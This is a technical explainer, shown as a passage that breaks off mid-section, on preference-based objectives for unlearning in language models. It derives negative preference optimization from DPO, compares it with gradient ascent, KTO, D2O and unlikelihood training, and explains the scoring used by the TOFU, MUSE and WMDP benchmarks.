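# Negative preference optimization and other preference-based objectives for language model unlearning

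## What is unlearning, and why treat it as preference learning?

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. Computer scientists proposed it in 2015 and at first worked mainly on image classifiers. They had privacy law in mind, because people in the European Union have a right to have their personal data erased, and a model may still reproduce a record after its owner has deleted it everywhere else. Large language models made the problem more pressing because they learn from text collected across the web and memorize some of it. Developers may now want to remove copyrighted novels, private facts about individuals, or technical knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

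Negative preference optimization (NPO) is one of several unlearning methods whose objectives come from preference learning, which developers use to train chat models to give answers that people like. Preference learning normally uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. The unlearning methods treat the answer the model should forget as the dispreferred one.

### The problem and its standard

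*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced NPO, describes unlearning in terms of four objects. The *forget set* holds the examples whose influence the developer wants to remove, each a prompt $x$ with its answer $y$. The *retain set* holds the examples on which the model should still perform well; in the textbook case, this is all the remaining training data. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning. The *retrained model* is trained from scratch without the forget set and is the standard that unlearning tries to match.

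Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make that standard precise. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on the retain set yields a probability distribution over possible models. Exact unlearning means that the unlearning procedure yields the same distribution. Approximate unlearning allows a distance between the two distributions up to some tolerance, and the distance may concern the weights or only the behaviour. One common version comes from differential privacy, the mathematical theory of limiting what a computation reveals about any one person's data. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

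$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with the two models exchanged. To check this condition directly, one would have to train and unlearn a great many copies of the model. Experiments on language models settle for less: they compare one unlearned model with one retrained model on a few statistics, or leave out the retrained model altogether.

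Retraining solves the problem by definition, but it is usually impractical for a large language model. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that it takes too much computation and requires the full training set, which a company that adapts somebody else's model does not have. Deletion requests also arrive one at a time. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give an example in which Alice asks for her data to be deleted and Bob asks 31 days later. European law gives the company 30 days for each request, so it cannot handle both together and would have to retrain the whole model twice.

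### Two goals under one name

Papers on unlearning pursue two different goals and often do not say which. One is to match the retrained model. *KUDA* (2026) requires the unlearned model to assign about the same probability as the retrained model to the answer for every example in the original training data. The other goal is to remove as much of the targeted knowledge as possible. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, call this "full removal", as opposed to "influence removal", and choose it for their own work. They require the model's loss on the forget set to end up far above its starting value, without a rise in the loss on other data. Some papers combine both goals. *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection* (2025) defines the objective as degrading performance on the forget set, then presents the same formulation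 as a way to approximate retraining with less compute.

The goals differ because a model retrained without the forget set can still answer some questions about it correctly. Asked about the genre of an unfamiliar novelist, it may guess correctly, and even a wrong guess will share words with the true answer. A model that refuses every such question scores lower than the retrained model on any measure of overlap, but behaves quite differently from it. Yoon and colleagues conclude that a lower score on forget data is not always better. They also describe the opposite failure. Suppose a developer trained a model on someone's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and must now unlearn them. The model may fail on every problem in that dataset but keep the general mathematical skill it gained from the traces. Whether it may keep that skill depends on whether the retrained model would have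 it, which can't be determined by testing on the forget set alone.

Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that the two goals usually lead to the same outcome. That is plausible while methods leave much of the knowledge behind, because removing more of it also brings the model closer to the retrained one. It no longer holds when a method leaves the model with less knowledge than the retrained one. For hazardous knowledge, removing as much as possible is a sensible aim, and Yoon and colleagues object mostly to calling it "unlearning", a term they would reserve for the deletion of a defined dataset.

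Meeting either goal does not establish what has happened inside the model. The knowledge may have been *removed*, which strictly means that nobody can recover it from the weights any more, or *suppressed*, which means that the model has stopped expressing it in the usual way. Researchers disagree about which of the two the common methods attempt. *SoK* (2025), a survey, classifies methods by intention and places gradient ascent and its variants among those intended to remove knowledge, though it asks whether they achieve this. Yoon and colleagues classify both gradient ascent and NPO as methods that suppress output likelihood.

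### Gradient ascent

The simplest way to unlearn is to run training backwards. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$; it is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the word pieces in which the model reads and writes. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. Gradient ascent turns the sign round and minimizes

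$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

so that each step makes the forget-set answers less probable. Developers commonly add a retain loss, which is the ordinary training loss on the retain set, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

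When the forget loss is gradient ascent, this sum is called gradient difference. Most alternatives to gradient ascent use the same form and change only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$.

The gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound. As an answer's probability approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity, so training keeps pushing down answers that the model no longer gives. When Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent by itself, general performance quickly dropped to zero. Similarity to the retrained model improved for a few steps and then fell, and the output turned to gibberish. They named this *catastrophic collapse*. Adding a term that protects the retain set does not always prevent it. In *TOFU*, by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), a model that had unlearned with such a term for two passes over the data answered a question about a novelist's plans with half a sentence and then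 the word "running" over and over.

### From human comparisons to DPO

Preference learning began because people find it hard to write down a formula for good behaviour but easy to say which of two attempts they prefer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network to learn a reward function from human comparisons, and a second system to maximise that reward. When the method is applied to language models, the model writes two answers to a prompt, a person picks one, and a reward model learns to predict such picks. Reinforcement learning then tunes the language model towards high reward, with a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from where it started.

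The link between rewards and picks is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a reward $r(x,y)$ and that people prefer the answer $y_w$ ("w" for win) to $y_l$ ("l" for lose) with probability

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives one half, and a large positive difference gives nearly one.

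Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the reward model and the reinforcement learning were both dispensable. The pipeline maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has a known solution, in which the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

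$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over all possible answers. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing except the model, the reference model and the data, the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

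$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

The log-ratio $h_\theta$ compares the model's probability for an answer with the probability under the reference model, which is the model before training. It starts at zero, rises if the answer becomes more likely and falls if it becomes less likely. The loss depends on the gap between the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred answers, so the model can reduce it by making the preferred answer more likely, the dispreferred one less likely, or both. The factor $\beta$ sets how large the gap must grow before the sigmoid is close to one and the pair has little further effect on training. A small $\beta$ therefore allows the model to move far from the reference model.

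With $\beta = 0.1$, a usual value, both log-ratios are zero before training, so $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss for the pair is 0.69. If the preferred answer later has a log-ratio of 5 and the dispreferred one has −15, the gap is 20, $\sigma(0.1 \times 20) = \sigma(2) = 0.88$, and the loss falls to 0.13. Over an answer of forty tokens, a log-ratio of −15 is a moderate change per token, with each token on average about 0.69 times as probable as before.

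The gradient of the loss is weighted by the sigmoid of the negated gap. In the example, this weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12, so a pair that the model already orders correctly contributes less to the gradient as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate. Papers on unlearning often multiply the loss by a constant such as $1/\beta$ or $2/\beta$. For a fixed $\beta$, this rescales the gradient without moving the minimum.

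### Forget-set answers as dispreferred answers

A forget set fits this scheme almost unchanged. For each prompt $x$, the answer $y$ that the model should stop giving serves as $y_l$. No one has to compare answers, because the deletion request already marks $y$ as dispreferred. The request does not provide a preferred answer $y_w$, and methods differ in how they handle this. Zhang and colleagues omit $y_w$ and keep only the part of the DPO loss that involves $y_l$, which gives NPO. Another option is to use "I don't know" as $y_w$. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, use an invented but plausible answer. They describe the choice as one between negative feedback alone and negative feedback combined with positive feedback, and argue that a model that learns only what not to write has no guidance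 on what to write instead.

The DPO loss is attractive compared with gradient ascent because it cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks once the model strongly prefers the chosen response in a pair. Gradient ascent does not scale down its updates in this way for examples the model has already unlearned.

DPO's purpose also gives a reason to doubt that it suits unlearning. It was meant to select among the behaviours a model is capable of while leaving its knowledge in place. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population holds. They write that it is useful for a model to be aware of the misconception, but undesirable for the model to assert it half the time. Unlearning aims to delete knowledge, but the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of particular answers to particular prompts. Training can lower those probabilities either by removing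 the fact from the model or by teaching the model not to state it.

### TOFU and its scores

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) lists TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and most used benchmarks for unlearning in language models. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has been the main benchmark for the preference-based methods. Its creators used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned existing models on all 4,000 pairs. The task is then to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20). Since the authors do not exist, everything the model can recall about them comes from the fine-tuning. Producing the retrained model therefore takes little compute, because it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set.

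The *truth ratio* measures whether a model still gives the true answer a higher probability than false ones. For the invented author Carmen Montenegro, who writes historical fiction, the test uses a paraphrase of the true answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and five false answers in the same form, one of which says "Romance". It computes each answer's probability per token, to avoid penalising long answers, then divides the average for the false answers by the value for the true one. If the true paraphrase gets 0.60 and the false answers average 0.12, the truth ratio is 0.2, a clear sign that the model retains the fact. If unlearning changes these values to 0.30 and 0.27, the ratio rises to 0.9 and the model barely favours the true answer. Definitions vary between papers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) divides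 the probability of the correct answer by the sum of the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers, so a high value means that the knowledge remains.

*Forget quality* compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained model over the whole forget set. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value above 0.05 counts as success, because the test then finds no significant difference between the two models' truth ratios. Since the goal is to match the retrained model, a method can overshoot. If unlearning makes "Historical Fiction" far less probable than every false genre, the truth ratios rise above those of the retrained model, which was never trained on data about Montenegro, and forget quality falls again.

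The p-value also depends on the number of questions, so passing the 1% task, which has only 40, is weak evidence of unlearning. Suppose that 30% of the unlearned model's truth ratios lie below some value, against 12.5% of the retrained model's, and that this is the widest gap between the two distributions. With the 400 questions of the 10% task, the p-value is about 0.00001 and the model fails. With 40 questions, the same gap gives a p-value above 0.5 and the model passes. Mekala and colleagues report p-values of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ on the 1% task and $2 \times 10^{-20}$ on the 10% task for a model that had unlearned nothing. In their results, gradient ascent passed the 1% task with 0.24 but failed the 10% task.

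*Model utility* measures how well a model performs outside the forget set. The benchmark uses questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world. It scores each kind of question on three measures: the probability of the right answer, the overlap between the model's own answer and the right one, and a rescaled truth ratio. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine scores, so a single low score reduces it sharply. Eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.05 give 0.31, compared with 0.81 for an ordinary average. Because the forget set is excluded, a model can produce gibberish on forget-set questions without lowering its utility. Mekala and colleagues found a gradient-difference model with a utility of 0.64, slightly above the retrained model's 0.62, that gave a sensible answer to only about 1% of the forget-set questions.

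*Extraction strength* needs no retrained model. It asks how much of the true answer one must feed to the model before it completes the rest word for word. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the shortest sufficient beginning has $k$, then

$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{T}.$$

If each word of "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction" counts as one token, the sentence has ten tokens. A model that produces the whole sentence from the question alone has an extraction strength of 1. A model that needs the first eight words before it adds "Historical Fiction" scores 0.2, and one that can't complete the sentence correctly from any prefix scores 0. The score should be low on forget data and high on retain data.

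Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared five measures and recommended extraction strength. They attacked unlearned models in four ways, including jailbreak prompts and a little further training on the forgotten data, and checked whether each measure ranked the models in the same order before and after. Extraction strength gave the most consistent rankings overall, but it requires an exact match. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that one persistent wrong token at the end brings the score to 0, so a model that always writes "Historical Novels" would count as having forgotten the genre completely.

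### MUSE and WMDP

MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests verbatim memory by giving the model the opening of a passage and measuring how closely the continuation follows the original, and it tests knowledge memory by asking questions about the content. Lower is better for both scores, and neither is compared with a retrained model's score. The privacy leakage score does use a retrained model. An attacker uses the model's loss to try to tell forget-set texts from similar texts that the model never saw, and the score is the relative difference between the attacker's success on the unlearned model and on the retrained one. Zero is ideal. A large negative value means that the loss on the forget-set texts is still unusually low, and a large positive value means that it has become abnormally high, which also lets an attacker identify them. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that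 the attack's results can vary a good deal with the sample of texts. MUSE also tests how methods handle larger forget sets and successive unlearning requests.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests hazardous knowledge. The published version has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing yields 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the split as roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark, chose questions on topics next to the truly dangerous ones to avoid publishing dangerous information. A method does well if accuracy falls on these questions and holds on general tests such as MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. No one can list the pretraining documents that taught the hazardous knowledge, so there is no retrained model to compare against, and the target is accuracy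 near 25%. A score far below that would be a bad sign, because a model can avoid the right option that consistently only if it can still recognize it in some way.

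## How does negative preference optimization work?

NPO starts from the DPO loss for a pair of answers, $-\log \sigma(\beta[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)])$, where $h_\theta$ is the log-ratio. Zhang and colleagues delete the term with the preferred answer $y_w$, write $y$ for the answer that remains, and multiply the loss by $2/\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{forget set}}\big[\log \sigma\big(-\beta\, h_\theta(x,y)\big)\big].$$

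The second form uses the probability ratio itself, $r = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so that $h_\theta = \log r$. Since $\sigma(-t) = 1/(1+e^{t})$, the term $-\log\sigma(-\beta \log r)$ equals $\log(1 + r^\beta)$, and

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + r^{\beta}\big)\big].$$

Before training, $r = 1$ for every answer and the loss is $(2/\beta)\log 2$. The loss falls towards zero as $r$ does, but never reaches it.

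### What remains of the preference model

Without $y_w$, there is no second reward to subtract, so the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ no longer cancels as it does in the derivation by Rafailov and colleagues. NPO still makes a kind of comparison, because its formula is the DPO loss with the log-ratio of $y_w$ held at zero. Training lowers the probability of the forget-set answer relative to that of an imaginary answer, which never changes. The loss doesn't specify this imaginary answer, so it doesn't determine what the model will write instead.

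Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBURN*, give a reading that compares two models instead of two answers. Suppose that someone sees the answer $y$ and has to guess whether the current model or the reference model wrote it. If both were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the current model a probability of $r/(1+r)$. Raising $r$ to the power $\beta$ makes the guess more or less confident:

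$$P = \frac{r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta} = \sigma(\beta \log r).$$

The NPO loss is $-(2/\beta)\log(1-P)$. Minimizing it makes the current model an ever less plausible author of the answer.

Yang and colleagues also state the aim as minimizing $\log P$ and treat the two versions as equivalent. Both push $P$ towards zero, but $\log P$ has no lower bound, and its gradient approaches a constant multiple of the gradient-ascent gradient as $r$ shrinks. The bound on the loss therefore comes from using $\log(1-P)$, not simply from including a reference model in the formula.

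### The gradient and the adaptive weight

To find the gradient, differentiate the loss of one example with respect to its log-ratio $h = \log r$:

$$\frac{d}{dh}\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta h}\big) = \frac{2e^{\beta h}}{1+e^{\beta h}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

The reference model does not depend on $\theta$, so the gradient of $h$ is simply the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The chain rule then gives

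$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}.$$

The factor $W$ is the *adaptive weight*. Gradient ascent has the same gradient, but with $W = 1$ throughout. In NPO, $W$ starts at 1 because Zhang and colleagues put $2/\beta$ in front of the loss, so the first NPO step is identical to the first gradient-ascent step. As the answer becomes less probable, $W$ falls towards 0. If the answer becomes more probable than it was originally, $W$ rises above 1, but never above 2.

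For a single example, NPO updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, and only the size of the update differs. In a batch, the direction changes too, because the gradient is an average over examples that NPO weights differently. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer whose log-ratio is still 0 has 75 times the weight of one whose log-ratio has reached −50, whereas gradient ascent weights them equally. All the tokens in an answer share one weight, though some later methods give each token its own.

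$W$ never reaches zero, so NPO keeps lowering the probability of every answer in the forget set for as long as training continues. On the forget set alone, the NPO and gradient ascent losses are both lowest when those answers have probability zero, but NPO moves the model towards that point more slowly. In a simplified setting, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, instead of linearly as it does under gradient ascent.

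### Gradient ascent as a limiting case

When $\beta$ goes to 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent. To prove it, hold the weights $\theta$ fixed, so that $h$ is just a number. The loss itself grows without limit, because its starting value is $(2/\beta)\log 2$, but that value doesn't depend on $\theta$ and can be subtracted:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{\beta h}\big) - \log 2\Big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\Big(1 + \frac{e^{\beta h}-1}{2}\Big).$$

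For small $\beta$, $e^{\beta h} - 1$ is approximately $\beta h$, and for small $u$, $\log(1+u)$ is approximately $u$. The right-hand side therefore tends to $(2/\beta)(\beta h/2) = h$, which is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Averaged over the forget set, the first term is the gradient-ascent loss and the second is a constant. The gradients also agree in this limit, because $r^\beta$ tends to 1 and so $W$ does too.

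The approximation holds only when $\beta |h|$ is small. For a fixed $\beta$, NPO therefore behaves much like gradient ascent until the log-ratio approaches $-1/\beta$ (about −10 for $\beta = 0.1$), and then slows down noticeably. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent, which never slows down. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the loss tends to $2\max(0, h)$, whose gradient is zero once an answer is less probable than before, so unlearning stops almost at once.

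Zhang and colleagues observed the first of these limits in a small classification problem with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. As they lowered $\beta$, the path NPO traced between forgetting and retention approached that of gradient ascent. They also point out that deleting the 1 inside $\log(1 + r^\beta)$ recovers gradient ascent. The loss becomes $2 \log r$, which is twice the gradient-ascent loss plus a constant, so the 1 keeps the NPO loss above zero.

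### An example with numbers

For an answer of forty tokens with $\beta = 0.1$, when the log-ratio has fallen to −20, $r^\beta = e^{-2} \approx 0.135$. The loss is then $20 \times \log 1.135 \approx 2.5$, and the weight is $0.271/1.135 \approx 0.24$. The table gives the same calculation for other stages of training.

| $\log r$ | Average factor on each token's probability | NPO loss | Adaptive weight $W$ | Fall in gradient-ascent loss |
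|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 13.9 | 1 | 0 |
| −10 | 0.78 | 6.3 | 0.54 | 10 |
| −20 | 0.61 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 20 |
| −50 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 50 |

Between the last two rows, gradient ascent lowers its loss by another 30. NPO can lower its loss by only 2.4, and by then the answer contributes little to the gradient.

The ratio $r$ compares whole answers, so even a value of $e^{-20}$, about two billionths, can reflect a modest drop in each token's probability. Over forty tokens, it is an average loss of half a nat per token (a nat is the unit of log-probability when the logarithm is natural). A token that had a probability of 0.95 would still have 0.58. If every token fell this way, each would remain the most likely choice at its position, and a model that always picks the most likely token would recite the answer word for word, even though the answer's weight had already dropped to a quarter.

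The fall may not be spread evenly across the words. In the sentence about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the whole −20 could fall on the two words "Historical Fiction", making each 22,000 times less probable while the probabilities of the other words stayed the same. The model would then no longer state the fact. The weight would still be 0.24, because it depends only on the total.

Answer length matters for the same reason. The log-probability of a ten-token answer has to fall by an average of two nats per token before its log-ratio reaches −20, four times as much as for the forty-token answer. Long answers therefore lose their weight after a smaller change in each token's log-probability. SimNPO divides the answer's log-probability by its length, which is why Fan and colleagues prefer a larger $\beta$ for it than for NPO.

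### One training step

A step of NPO with a retain loss proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a batch of prompts and answers from the forget set, and another from the retain set.
2. Run the current model over each forget-set prompt followed by its answer. The text is already there, so one forward pass gives the probability of every token after those before it. Add up the logarithms for the answer's tokens, leaving out the prompt's, to get $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.
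3. Do the same with the reference model, without tracking gradients, to get $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. These sums never change, so a developer can also compute them once before training and store them.
4. Subtract the second sum from the first to get $\log r$, compute $(2/\beta)\log(1 + e^{\beta \log r})$ for each example, and average over the batch.
5. Run the current model over the retain batch, compute the ordinary training loss, multiply it by the coefficient $\lambda$, and add it to the result of step 4.
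6. Compute the gradient of the total and update the weights.

The adaptive weight does not appear in the code, because automatic differentiation produces it from the loss. With $\beta = 0.1$, the forget loss in the first step has to be 13.9 whatever the data, which provides a simple check on an implementation.

In their TOFU experiments, Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, batches of 32 and ten passes over the forget set, so unlearning the 400 questions of the 10% task takes about 125 updates. Some versions replace the retain loss in step 5 with the divergence between the current model and the reference model on the retain set, which requires another pass through the reference model. Yang and colleagues note that NPO was designed to work without retain data, but that people often add a retain term to protect general knowledge.

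Zhang and colleagues raised the coefficient $\lambda$ to 5 for forgetting half of TOFU and to 12 for forgetting 90%, and kept the NPO term's coefficient at 1. Only the ratio of the two matters much, because the AdamW optimizer they used rescales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels any constant in front of the whole loss. The factor $2/\beta$ therefore has some practical importance, since omitting it when $\beta = 0.1$ makes the NPO term twenty times weaker relative to the retain loss. Dorna and colleagues found that the TOFU and MUSE implementations of NPO use different formulations, so a coefficient that works in one codebase may not work in another.

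### Choosing β

Setting $W = 1/2$ in the formula for the weight gives $\log r = -(\log 3)/\beta$. The weight has halved when the log-ratio reaches −110 for $\beta = 0.01$, −11 for 0.1, and −2.2 for 0.5. For a forty-token answer, a log-ratio of −2.2 means the average token has become only about 5% less probable.

The usual starting point, taken from DPO, is $\beta = 0.1$, which Zhang and colleagues use for their DPO and KTO baselines. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) found that 0.2 worked better than other values between 0.01 and 1. Wang and colleagues, whose comparison of measures favoured extraction strength, tuned NPO extensively on TOFU and recommend $\beta = 0.5$ with $\lambda = 20$. This combination is cautious because the forget term weakens early and the retain loss has much more weight. In their classification problem,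 Zhang and colleagues chose $\beta = 1$ when the forget and retain examples came from different distributions and $\beta = 10$ when the inputs came from the same one.

This sensitivity makes comparisons between methods harder to trust. In *Forget What Comes Next*, Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) observe that papers typically compare one checkpoint per method, because exploring the settings takes a lot of compute, and that this makes the rankings unreliable. When NPO loses to a newer method, the reason may be a poor choice of $\beta$ or $\lambda$.

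### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

NPO was not the first preference loss that works without pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed for training chat models, uses single answers that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable. The name refers to the psychologists' prospect theory, according to which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from some reference point and become less sensitive the further they are from it. With the default weighting, the loss for an undesirable answer is

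$$\ell_{\text{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log r)\big) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log r - z_0)\big), \qquad z_0 = \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The sign inside the sigmoid is reversed for a desirable answer. The reference point $z_0$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's. Sampling enough answers to compute it would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the batch, averaging the log-ratios, and setting negative averages to zero. No gradient flows through this estimate.

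Apart from the constant $2/\beta$, the KTO loss differs from NPO in two ways. First, KTO minimizes a sigmoid, while NPO minimizes the negative logarithm of a sigmoid. The KTO gradient therefore contains the factor $\beta\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which approaches zero both when an answer has become very improbable and when it has become much more probable than under the reference model. The NPO weight approaches 2 in the second case. Ignoring such answers can help with human feedback, because some of the labels are wrong. This difference matters less for unlearning, because every answer starts at $r = 1$ and training lowers $r$, and both factors then shrink in proportion to $r^\beta$. Second, KTO includes $z_0$, which grows as the model drifts away from the reference model. For answers already below the reference point, a larger $z_0$ makes KTO lower their probability less strongly.

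Ethayarajh and colleagues tested both features. Replacing the sigmoid with its logarithm lowered the score by 11.0 points on a set of school mathematics problems and by 9.4 on a set of hard reasoning tasks, while removing $z_0$ lowered the scores by 4.0 and 3.6. These tests measured general ability after training on both good and bad answers, so they are weak evidence about which loss works better for unlearning.

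The KTO baseline in the NPO paper uses a different loss from the original KTO. Zhang and colleagues kept only undesirable answers and used the log-sigmoid, which gives $(2/\beta)\log(1 + r^\beta e^{-\beta z_0})$. This is the NPO loss with $\log r$ shifted down by the divergence $z_0$. If $z_0$ is 10 nats and $\beta = 0.1$, the shift lowers the gradient weight at $r = e^{-20}$ from 0.24 to 0.09. Their comparison with NPO therefore tests whether the shift helps, but it does not show how the original KTO would perform.

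### Distributional dispreference optimization

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, arrived at the NPO loss independently and rejected it. They wanted to make chat models less harmful using only answers that people had marked as bad, because they found that many of the "good" answers in preference datasets were themselves harmful. Dropping $y_w$ from DPO left them with $\log(1 + r^\beta)$, which is NPO without the constant. They expected this to cause "catastrophic unlearning", their term for damage to the model's general usefulness, and added something for the bad answer to lose against. Their loss, distributional dispreference optimization, is

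$$\ell_{\text{D}^2\text{O}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} h_\theta(x, y_i) - \alpha\, h_\theta(x,y)\Big),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_K$ are answers that the model itself generated. (The general form allows different reference models for the two terms, but the experiments used the original model for both.) DPO has one human-approved answer in the first position, NPO has zero, and this loss has an average over the model's own answers, with $K = 11$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$. Each step therefore raises the probability of the generated answers as well as lowering that of the bad one.

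Removing the generated answers from the loss turns it back into NPO, and Duan and colleagues tried this on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. On their harmfulness score, where lower is better, the original model had 1.36, the NPO form −0.91 and the full method −4.27. GPT-4 preferred the full method's answers to the original model's in 62% of cases, against 34% for the NPO form. The generated answers helped, but the results do not show that the model collapses without them. The helpfulness score fell from −11.9 for the original model to −13.5 for the NPO form and −13.2 for the full method. Even gradient ascent left the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, unchanged at 38.6, which suggests that the training was too mild to expose the difference between a bounded and an unbounded loss.

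The method is not easy to apply to unlearning. When asked about the forget set, a model that has memorized the answers will tend to repeat them, so the first term would reinforce the answers that the second is meant to suppress. Duan and colleagues met a similar problem with harmful answers and addressed it by adding moral instructions to the prompt during generation. Without those instructions, the harmfulness score improved only to 1.09.

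### Unlikelihood training

An older loss with a lower bound needs neither pairs nor a reference model. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. At each position they chose a set $C$ of unwanted tokens, such as words that had already occurred in the passage, and minimized

$$-\alpha\sum_{c \in C}\log\big(1 - p(c)\big) - \log p(x_t),$$

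where $p$ is the model's probability for a token at that position and $x_t$ is the correct next token. The second term is ordinary training, so the model also learns which token to write instead. To use the first term for unlearning, one would put the tokens of the forget-set answer in $C$.

The effect is easiest to see on a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability $p$. Gradient ascent lowers the logit of an unwanted token with a gradient of size $1-p$, which grows as the token becomes less probable. For the unlikelihood term with $\alpha = 1$, the gradient has size $p$, so it shrinks as the token becomes less probable. NPO's gradient also shrinks, but its weight depends on how much the probability of the whole answer has changed since the start of training. Even an answer that was very improbable under the original model therefore starts with a weight of 1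 under NPO, whereas the unlikelihood term has little effect on tokens that were improbable from the start.

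## Why does it avoid the collapse of gradient ascent, and how far?

Zhang and colleagues argue that NPO should be more stable than gradient ascent because its loss has a lower bound and its gradient shrinks as the adaptive weight falls. Other papers often cite only the bound. For instance, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, credit the bound on their own unlearning loss with preventing divergence. In NPO's case, though, the shrinking gradient is what makes it more stable.

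### The floor and the fading gradient

The NPO loss approaches its lower bound only as the log-ratio $h$ goes to minus infinity, so training never reaches it. This bound exists for every value of $\beta$, including values so small that NPO is practically gradient ascent. With $\beta = 0.001$, for instance, the adaptive weight halves only when the log-ratio reaches about −1,100.

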